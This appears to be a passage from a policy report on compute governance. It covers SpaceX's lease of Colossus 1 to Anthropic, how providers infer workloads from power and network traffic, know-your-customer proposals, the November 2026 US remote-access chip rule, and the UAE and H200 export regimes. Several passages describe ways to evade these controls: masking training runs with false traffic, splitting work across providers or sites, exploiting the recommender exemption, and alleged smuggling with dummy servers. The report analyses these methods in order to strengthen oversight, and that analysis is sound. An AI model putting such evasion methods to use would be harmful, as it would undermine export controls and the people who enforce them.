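SpaceX is also one of Anthropic's competitors. It was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 when it signed the lease, and it told investors that whoever controls the "physical stack" of chips, data centres and power will determine the future of AI. Taking back Colossus 1 would slow a rival and free the chips for SpaceX's own use or for a new tenant.

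This makes the threat to withdraw more believable, since SpaceX, unlike Svensson's aid donors, has no charitable reason to forgive a breach.

But Anthropic can't tell whether SpaceX would take the chips back for safety or for commercial reasons, and Musk had already given a commercial reason when he said that SpaceX might need them. The risk of losing the chips despite good conduct weakens Anthropic's incentive to comply, and its best response is to depend less on SpaceX. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it already leases chips itself and places them in data centres run by partners. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic's commitments total about $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, so the SpaceX agreements account for at most 13 per cent.

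Withdrawal might also do little for humanity. SpaceX would use the chips for Grok or rent them to another developer, and research on them would continue under different management. Grok has a poor record. According to Euronews (2026), it generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days in early 2026, along with images of minors, which led regulators on three continents to investigate.

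A contract could reduce the conflict of interest by having an independent assessor decide whether there was harm, and by barring SpaceX from using the recovered chips for its own models for about a year. SpaceX would then gain less from a false accusation, but it would also have less reason to act on a true one. It might want compensation for agreeing to such terms.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

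SpaceX could check some conditions much better than the one Musk announced. Heim and colleagues think the information providers already have is largely enough to establish how much compute a customer used and for what type of work.

The amount of computation can be estimated from the number of chips and how long they run. If each of Colossus 1's 220,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, together they could perform 2.2 × 10^20. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that the site achieves a third of that speed. The site would then perform 10^26 operations in about 16 days, a threshold American regulators have used to identify the largest training runs. Anthropic could do that more than five times during a 90-day notice period.

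Power use can narrow the estimate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and a small fraction of that when idle, so an electricity meter can show whether a tenant is using the chips it pays for.

To identify the type of work, a provider can look at how the chips communicate and how their power use changes. These are the usual patterns:

| Sign | Training a large model | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
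| Chips working together | Thousands, often for weeks | Small groups that answer separate requests |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy across the whole cluster | Mostly within each group |
| Traffic with the internet | Little | Constant |
| Power use | High and steady, with brief dips when all the chips pause | Varies with demand over the day |

Some research does not fit either column. When developers train a model by trial and error, the model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers looks like serving customers, except that little traffic leaves the building. A developer can also train models, run experiments and serve customers at the same site at once, which would make the signals harder to interpret. To hide a training run, a developer could add false traffic, although this would waste chip time.

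These signs also can't distinguish safety research from capability research, which can use the same number of chips for the same number of days. A provider could use the signs to enforce a condition such as "no training run above a certain size on these chips", but not "only safety research".

How much SpaceX sees of Anthropic's work depends on how it runs the site. When many customers share a cluster, the provider has to assign chips to each one and keeps records of the assignments. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and may schedule its own jobs. In that case, SpaceX would still have the electricity bills and could measure the traffic leaving the building, but it might know little about which chips worked together. It sees none of the work Anthropic does with Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

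The records are commercially sensitive too. If the power draw at Colossus 1 stopped following the daily rise and fall in customer use and stayed high for weeks, SpaceX could infer that Anthropic was training a new model. A tenant will therefore resist giving such data to a landlord that competes with it, but might more readily accept a rule requiring the landlord to pass the data to a regulator and not use them itself.

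Heim and colleagues list four roles for compute providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them. As landlord in Memphis, SpaceX has physical custody of the machines that run a competitor's most valuable models, so Anthropic depends on it for security as well as compute. Musk has claimed the role of enforcer but has not said how SpaceX would verify what Anthropic does.

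### Know-your-customer checks for compute

Governments could set rules for all large compute providers instead of leaving each one to set its own conditions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such a scheme for the United States. Cloud companies would verify the identity of large customers, keep records about them and report high-risk ones to the government, as banks do.

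Egan and Heim mainly wanted to give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI and to close a gap in its export controls, since a foreign company barred from buying advanced chips can sometimes rent them. They also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can limit or suspend a customer's access at any time.

The scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would set with industry. Egan and Heim called for a "dynamic" threshold, one that changes over time so that it covers only the development of the most advanced models. If the threshold is too low, cloud companies have to investigate universities and ordinary businesses. If it stays fixed while chips improve, it will catch more and more routine work. But better algorithms may let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold.

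A customer could also stay below the threshold by dividing its work between providers. This is difficult for a single training run, in which thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, but easy for a research programme made up of many small experiments. Only a government that combined all the providers' reports could see the total.

The know-your-customer scheme would have added little for Colossus 1, since Anthropic is publicly known to be the tenant and Musk had met its senior staff. Such checks are most useful against a customer who hides behind another company.

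In October 2023, days after Egan and Heim published their proposal, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report the cluster. At the assumed chip speed, Colossus 1 has more than twice that capacity. The order also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that included identity checks on all foreign customers, under a 2021 order, but the Biden administration left office without finalising it.

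President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic rented Colossus 1. The Commerce Department still warned cloud companies in May 2025 that they might need an export licence if they knew that a customer based in China would use advanced chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence. In November 2026 the government addressed remote access to AI chips again in a rule that covers foreign data centres.

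California came closest to imposing a duty on companies that rent compute to American customers. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have applied to anyone who operated a cluster above the same threshold of 10^20 operations a second. Before renting out enough compute to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to find out who the customer was and whether it planned to train such a model. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, put safety duties on developers but not on the companies that rent them compute. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires the developer to notify the authorities when a model's training passes 10^25 operations.

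## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but its rules governed who bought the hardware, where it went and for whom. A data centre that rented out its chips over the internet shipped nothing to its customers. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended the restrictions to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not specify whether that phrase covered renting.

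Demand for AI chips moved to China's neighbours. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some chips on to China, but renting remote access to them was easier and appeared to be legal.

BIS set out to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency collects comments, and comments on this one are due by 19 January 2027. Because of an executive order, the rule uses "SI" (super intelligence) where earlier rules used "AI".

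### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was much broader. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with terms that depended on which of three groups the country was in. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) lists 18 countries in the most favoured group. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo would have received no chips. Each country in the middle group, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have faced a cap on the total computing power it could import. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025) compared this to Allied rationing in the First World War.

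Buyers in the middle group could import chips outside the cap in two ways. They could place small orders without a licence, up to a limit that the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Or BIS could approve a data centre operator as a "validated end user", with one version of the status for companies that operated around the world and another for companies that wanted to build in a single country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed estimated that a company with the national version could have imported more than six times as much computing power as the rule otherwise allowed its whole country.

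Approval came with security and reporting conditions, and BIS limited where the global operators could put their chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the aim as giving the best chips to companies and countries willing to accept safety and security measures. This was conditional access on a very large scale, and the conditions applied to data centre operators.

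The programme never started. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The November 2026 rule formally removes the country groups, the caps, the data centre approvals and a control on exporting model weights. BIS kept an older, general validated end-user programme.

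The Diffusion Rule would have counted chips by country, while the rule that replaced it depends mainly on where the data centre's customers have their headquarters.

### What needs a licence

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from certain places. These are Macau and 24 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China.

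The limit is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. If a newer chip were two and a half times as fast, 300 of them would reach the limit.

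BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning separate sites networked to share work as one pool, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. It does not add up sites without such a connection, even if the same Chinese company rents all of them.

Law firms differ on how an operator should count access by several Chinese customers at one site. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the combined access of all the listed companies there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group. If Katten's approach is enough to comply, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence.

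BIS also says that an older control, which dates from 2023, already covered some rentals. In its reading, chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. The old control therefore looks at a customer's share of the data centre and the new one at the amount it rents, so they catch different arrangements:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s a Chinese company rents | Share of the data centre | TPP rented | Old control, as BIS reads it | New control |
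|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 80% | 6.4 million | Licence | No licence |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 12.8 million | Licence | Licence |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 32 million | No licence | Licence |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.2 million | No licence | No licence |

BIS generally presumes it will refuse licences for direct sales to Chinese companies, except for some weaker chips, but it will consider applications under the new control case by case. It could in principle grant a licence on condition that the Chinese tenant do only a certain kind of work, and it would then have to check whether the tenant complied.

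Both controls apply to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside them, because no chip leaves the United States. The Biden administration's unfinished rule on identity checks would have covered that customer.

### What a company can do with 750 chips

BIS wants to keep listed companies from getting enough computing power for "training or running of advanced SI models". The limit should hold back training much more than running. A cluster of 750 H100s has a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that, it would perform 3 × 10^17. A training run of 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's notification threshold, would then take about 390 days. Larger clusters finish much sooner:

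| H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 39 days | 390 days | 10.6 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 20,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days | 145 days |

A model that took more than a year to train would be out of date when finished, so a company that stayed under the limit would probably not try to train a leading model this way.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion operations to produce it. Chips often run at a smaller fraction of their peak when they answer separate requests, so suppose these reach 10 per cent. The cluster would then produce 375,000 tokens a second, enough for about 65 million 500-token answers a day, not counting the computation needed to read the questions. A company with a few million users could serve them from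 one data centre and never need a licence. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the cluster could give only about 3 million answers a day, so a company offering long, complex tasks to many users would reach the limit much sooner.

The limit applies to the combined speed of the chips a customer rents, not to how long the customer keeps them. A company that rented 700 H100s for a year would get nearly twice as much computation as one that rented 20,000 for a week, but only the second would be over the limit.

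Smaller research jobs also fit under the threshold. A company could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and run different experiments on each, or use all 7,000 to generate training data. Scattered sites work poorly compared with one cluster for a large training run, but they suit experiments and data generation, which take up most research compute in Denain and Wu's estimates. The rule would therefore delay a Chinese company's largest training runs more than its research as a whole.

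### How the supplier is supposed to know

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under American export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The supplier also cannot protect itself by not asking, because it must obtain information about the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers.

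National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats a data centre's refusal or inability to answer as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping anything. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) goes further and interprets the rule as making BIS presume that the supplier knew. Katten's account reconciles the two by explaining that BIS will presume knowledge unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

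If a data centre keeps its customers secret, BIS can hold up the next delivery on that ground alone, without proving what happens inside. An honest operator can identify its customers fairly easily, since it already knows who pays it.

But the answers concern ownership, and each party relies on the one below it. The data centre checks its customer, the supplier reviews those checks, and BIS can ask the supplier for its records. If a customer hides its Chinese parent behind a convincing front company, the data centre and the supplier may both pass on the false answer in good faith.

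The rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to it. Applying this provision takes more than checking the customer's identity. If a French company rents 2,000 H100s in Norway and does some work for a client in Shanghai, the operator can confirm that the company is French and count the chips, but only the company knows how many are used for the client's model. The rest of the rule can mostly be applied without investigating a customer's internal use.

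Katten recommends that operators use their contracts to obtain written statements of what customers will do with the compute, including any model training, to ban resale and use by the listed companies, and to keep the right to audit, suspend and terminate. It advises lenders to make compliance a condition of their loans. If operators and lenders follow this advice, the rule will put conditions into thousands of private agreements that BIS never sees. Many of these conditions could be firmer than the one Musk announced for Colossus, because they would be written into a contract and an operator that ignored them could lose its supply of chips.

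### Duties that continue after the sale

Chips last for years and a data centre can change its customers in a day, so a check at the time of sale would soon be out of date. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer of the chips, even if nobody moves them. If a data centre in Norway bought 5,000 H100s for local customers and later decided to rent 1,000 to a Chinese company, its owner or operator would first need a licence. The requirement applies even to an owner that had no part in the original import. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

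Suppliers that ship without a licence have to tell the recipient about this duty. They also cannot avoid it by building the chips into a foreign product. American export rules often exempt foreign goods that contain only a small amount of American content, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new control has no such exemption. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China itself, published in the Federal Register, already included a related requirement that buyers screen their remote users.

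A data centre that already provided more than the limit to a listed company has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In that time, a Chinese company that rents 20,000 H100s and runs them at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a large model.

The penalty for these existing arrangements also affects some operators more than others. An operator that plans to expand needs a steady supply of American chips and would lose a great deal by keeping one Chinese tenant. An operator that built a single data centre for such a tenant already has its chips and might care little about future deliveries, although it would eventually need spare parts and replacements. BIS has other penalties, including its Entity List of companies that Americans may not supply without a licence, but these too mostly cut off future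 trade.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The limit depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it rents, with an exception for one purpose. A listed company may rent any amount without a licence if it uses the power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier made.

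BIS says that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also lets Asian data centres keep some of their business with Chinese retailers and social media companies, which would otherwise have to leave or wait for licences.

The definition is narrow and excludes systems that generate text, images, video, software or other new content. A video app could therefore use the chips to choose which clips to show, but not to write captions for them. Compliance is hard to check from outside, because a large recommender can look much like a language model, both in training and in use. Unless the operator has a right to inspect the code and data, both it and BIS must rely on what the customer tells them.

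A customer that followed the exemption's terms could still use it to train more models. Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 H100-equivalent chips in China, of which 4,000 run its recommender and 6,000 train language models. It rents 4,000 chips in Malaysia, moves its recommender there and reports everything accurately. It can now train language models on all 10,000 of its own chips, two-thirds more than before. This breaks no term, because the rented chips run only the recommender, which the exemption allows.

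Two obstacles would reduce this effect. Recommendations have to reach users quickly, which favours machines near them, and the company would have to send data about its users abroad. A company whose customers are already in South-East Asia would face fewer of these obstacles. The exemption does not cap capacity. BIS could have limited the leak by setting a cap, for example at the amount a company was already renting for recommendations in November 2026.

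Companies can't yet be sure the exemption will last. The rule's operative text removes the licence requirement for recommender systems, but Katten points out that, under the preamble, operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Five countries and monthly reports

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will pass chips on to prohibited users. When it reviews an application, it will consider how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials. Holland & Knight reports a separate requirement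 for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between approved companies.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence. Their suppliers must instead report each month the buyers, the buyers' owners, and the chips' destination, model, quantity and TPP. An American cloud company could therefore open a data centre in Johor without waiting for approval, but would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP of its capacity to a Chinese company.

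The reports should give BIS a running count of the chips that enter these countries under the exemption, but they will not show who uses the chips. Other governments may supply some of that evidence, because BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences ranging from import restrictions to tighter limits on their own chip purchases. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If a data centre declared 2,000 chips but drew enough power for 10,000, inspectors would have reason to investigate it.

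A company that could neither buy nor rent chips might design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. The rule also restricts this option by giving chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a designer in certain countries falls outside the controls.

### Whether BIS may regulate a service

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to enforce all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports of goods, software and technology. For years BIS advised that providing computational capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud companies widely relied on that advice.

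The Remote Access Security Act would have extended BIS's authority to cover access through cloud computing, and BIS argued for it. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January by an overwhelming majority, but it has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new powers, and finds it notable that BIS went ahead without them.

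BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It regulates the chips, which remain subject to American rules after they leave the country, and restricts what later owners may do with them. It does not claim to license the rental of computing time in general. Export controls have long restricted other uses of exported goods, such as in weapons programmes. The weak point is the claim that a change of customer is a "transfer". When a data centre closes one account and opens another, the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner, and the new customer receives a service.

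Not all parts of the rule depend on that claim. A supplier that ships chips to a data centre knowing it will serve a Chinese company is still exporting hardware, and requiring a licence for that looks like an ordinary end-use control. The licence requirement for an operator that merely changes its customers is more open to legal challenge, and so is the 90-day deadline for existing arrangements. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified the prohibition that those licences would lift. If a court struck down only these parts, BIS could still stop new chips from going to data centres with known Chinese tenants, but would have less power over the chips already there.

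BIS also says that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips destined for a Chinese company as the recipient, and that it always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user. It tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that followed the earlier advice now has to choose between reporting conduct it believed was legal and hoping that BIS does not investigate. Some may report and stop, which would help BIS learn how large the trade had become.

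The earlier advice had limits, as the May 2025 warning about military and intelligence uses showed. But that warning was much narrower than a licence requirement for every data centre with a majority Chinese user.

### Arguments for and against the rule

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said that the rule closed loopholes China had exploited for years and called it an important step towards protecting America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Forbidding a sale makes little sense if the same company can rent the same computing power, and this argument is strongest for the large clusters that the rule covers.

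BIS says it still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that he had resigned days earlier over an alleged Chinese spy's link to one of Nvidia's customers.

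The law firms that advise the industry mostly object to the cost and the uncertainty. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low", since the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export small orders of more than twice as much computing power without a licence. But the Diffusion Rule's figure applied to what a buyer could import, while the new one applies to what a data centre may provide to listed companies. Under the new control, a European data centre with no Chinese customers can import any number of chips without a licence, although its suppliers still have to ask about its customers.

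Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues in the public comments. A higher limit would spare more ordinary business customers and their landlords the cost of applying for licences, but would also allow larger training runs. At 24 million TPP, the 10^25 run would take about 190 days instead of 390. Holland & Knight says chip designers in countries such as Israel may face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, because the rule does not let them qualify for the automatic authorisation that designers in some allied countries can get.

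## AI chips sold against assurances to the Gulf states and China

BIS has limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, but since January 2026 it has been willing to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to companies inside China if the seller vouches for the buyers' conduct. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), it lets approved companies import advanced chips without a licence. In both countries, the American government relies on promises about chips that will stay there for years.

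### Microsoft and G42

The Emirati arrangement began as a deal between two companies in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that the UAE's national security adviser oversees, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board (Fortune, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which binds them but not the US and UAE governments, though they consulted both on the text. Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better on security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. Microsoft mentions auditing standards but does not name an outside auditor or a penalty for breach.

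Under separate export licences, the Biden administration allowed Microsoft to build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's TPP, so by that measure the total is about 26,000 H100s. Both sets of licences had security conditions.

Microsoft runs these chips in its own data centres, where it serves models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others to Emirati customers. An American company therefore holds the machines and the customer records, can close accounts, and is subject to American courts if it breaks the terms.

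G42 will run other chips itself. The United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025 to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE agreed to invest more in American data centres, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the website of the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed. American technology companies and G42 will build and operate the campus together. In a press release published by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said it would run its chips inside a "Regulated Technology Environment" that follows BIS guidelines, with access controls, staff screening, logging and separation of regulated machines from others.

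In February 2026 G42 also announced its "intent" to build a system that shows where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It also plans to track the tokens its clusters process. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, published by the UAE Embassy, describes the system as a pilot and quotes Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, calling it "a voluntary framework". The embassy says the system will check users' identity by showing in real time whether anyone who breaks American or Emirati law is using the clusters. An American official could learn from a count of tokens by account how much each customer used, but G42's announcement does not explain how the system would reveal what the customer was working on.

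### Approval without a licence

Before the pilot had finished, BIS allowed some recipients to import advanced AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect on 10 July, exempts the Emirati government's agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and X.AI. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, and the general bans on weapons-related uses and on exports to barred users apply to everyone.

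The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved company may import, and G42's approval does not depend on its monitoring system. BIS has also lost a convenient way to set terms for companies that no longer need a licence. Microsoft's earlier licences, for example, specified a number of chips and a set of security conditions.

BIS did keep one strong control over G42 and Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so access ends if officials do nothing, whereas Svensson's aid donors had to act to stop a payment. But under the rule, the two companies are expected to become American companies by that date, a change that would not show how they use their chips. If they do not, they must apply again, and BIS will then consider their "compliance capabilities and track record". Records from the monitoring system would be useful evidence then.

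G42 would lose a lot if it were refused more chips, because most of the chips for the campus have yet to arrive. The first 500 megawatts, due in 2026, are a tenth of the planned total. The threat of refusal will weaken as the campus fills, because the chips already installed would stay in Abu Dhabi. The rule also justifies the UAE's new status by its military cooperation and its investments in the United States, and an administration that values those may be reluctant to cut off the country's leading AI company over a breach of cloud rules.

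### The terms for H200 sales to China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow the sale to China of the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200's TPP is about 16,000, much the same as the H100's.

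The exporter makes the promises to BIS, including those about the buyer. The limits on quantity are the easiest to check. For any given chip, China may receive no more than half the computing power that American customers have bought. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would have filled them. BIS can check most of this against the exporter's sales records. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, estimates that the cap would allow up to 900,000 H200s, twice what China's own chipmakers could produce in 2026. No better public estimate seems to exist.

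The conditions on identity bar military and intelligence users and companies on the Entity List from buying the chips or using them remotely. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers and name any cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places.

The end-use conditions rule out military and intelligence uses and work on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, but they do not restrict commercial AI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could use every H200 it bought to train the most capable model possible without breaking its promises. Only the quantity cap addresses an overseer's worry about how fast Chinese AI is advancing.

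A buyer that rents out the chips promises that neither it nor its cloud customers will pass the weights of a model trained on them to anyone the exporter has not disclosed to BIS, unless BIS agrees. This promise could be easier to check from outside than most conditions on use, because publishing the weights online would be a visible breach. The company could still claim that it trained the model on other chips.

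An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment, and must do so in the United States. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said, but gives BIS no information about the buyer. The requirement also brings foreign-made chips into the United States before they go to China. Covington (2026), a law firm, reports that the President imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of similar chips the day before the rule took effect. The duty is probably how the government meant to collect its fee.

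BIS says it "will routinely confirm" what exporters certify, using "any methods it deems appropriate". But American inspectors can't enter a data centre in China without Beijing's consent, so they would mostly review paperwork that came from the buyer. An exporter that lies to BIS faces penalties at home. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS can fine a foreign buyer on its own, but criminal cases depend on arrest and extradition. BIS can also refuse the next licence.

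| | Microsoft in the UAE | G42 and Core42 | H200 buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Approved by name | Approved by name until 6 April 2027 | Licensed buyers, no military or listed users |
| Quantity | Set by licence until July 2026, no limit since | No limit in the July rule | Half of American sales of the same chip |
| Purpose | General export bans on weapons and some other uses | The same bans | No military, intelligence or weapons use |
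| Who can check | Microsoft, which runs the machines, and a BIS officer based in the UAE | G42's own monitoring and the BIS officer | The exporter on paper, and inspectors if Beijing agrees |
| Main penalty | Loss of approval, American legal penalties | Loss of approval | No further licences, fines |

### How many H200s have arrived

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, although about ten buyers had approval (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's figure covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

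China has done as much as the United States to limit H200 sales to Chinese companies. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that China grants case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. That requirement is odd because the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so BIS would have to set aside its published policy to approve those sales.

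The full allowance would be a large amount of computing power wherever the chips were located. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H200s would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

Under case-by-case review, the terms also depend heavily on the officials who apply them. In November The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

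### Checks available now

Avellar, an independent researcher, and Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe ten checks that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could put in place within about a year. Six cover where the chips are, two cover who has them and two cover what they are used for. The researchers rated the checks using their own judgement, not tests, and gave neither of the checks on use the top rating for effectiveness.

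A supplier can have an auditor check company registries, annual reports and financial statements to see whether the buyer's declared use of the chips is plausible given its real business. A small biology laboratory that ordered thousands of chips would attract attention. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method low, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the order. The method is even weaker against the largest buyers. A company such as Tencent has an obvious commercial use for 100,000 chips, so the check would raise no doubts, whatever Tencent did with them.

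The other check on use adds up the computing power a cloud company provides to each customer, using allocation logs and bills. If cloud companies shared their records, this check would suit a quantity limit like the one in the remote-access rule, which BIS issued after the paper came out.

Site visits are rated highly for establishing where chips are. Inspectors compare the serial numbers in the racks with those reported to BIS, but BIS's records show what exporters have shipped over time, not what a data centre holds today. Visits are also expensive, and a prepared host can stage them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace machines that had already gone to China, and that one of the men posed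 as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection. The allegations have not been tested in court, but they explain why Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to verify visitors' credentials and check that the machines work.

Video inspections cost less than in-person ones but are easier to fake, since software can now generate convincing live video of a server room. An auditor can make faking harder by directing the camera and asking staff to hold up a code.

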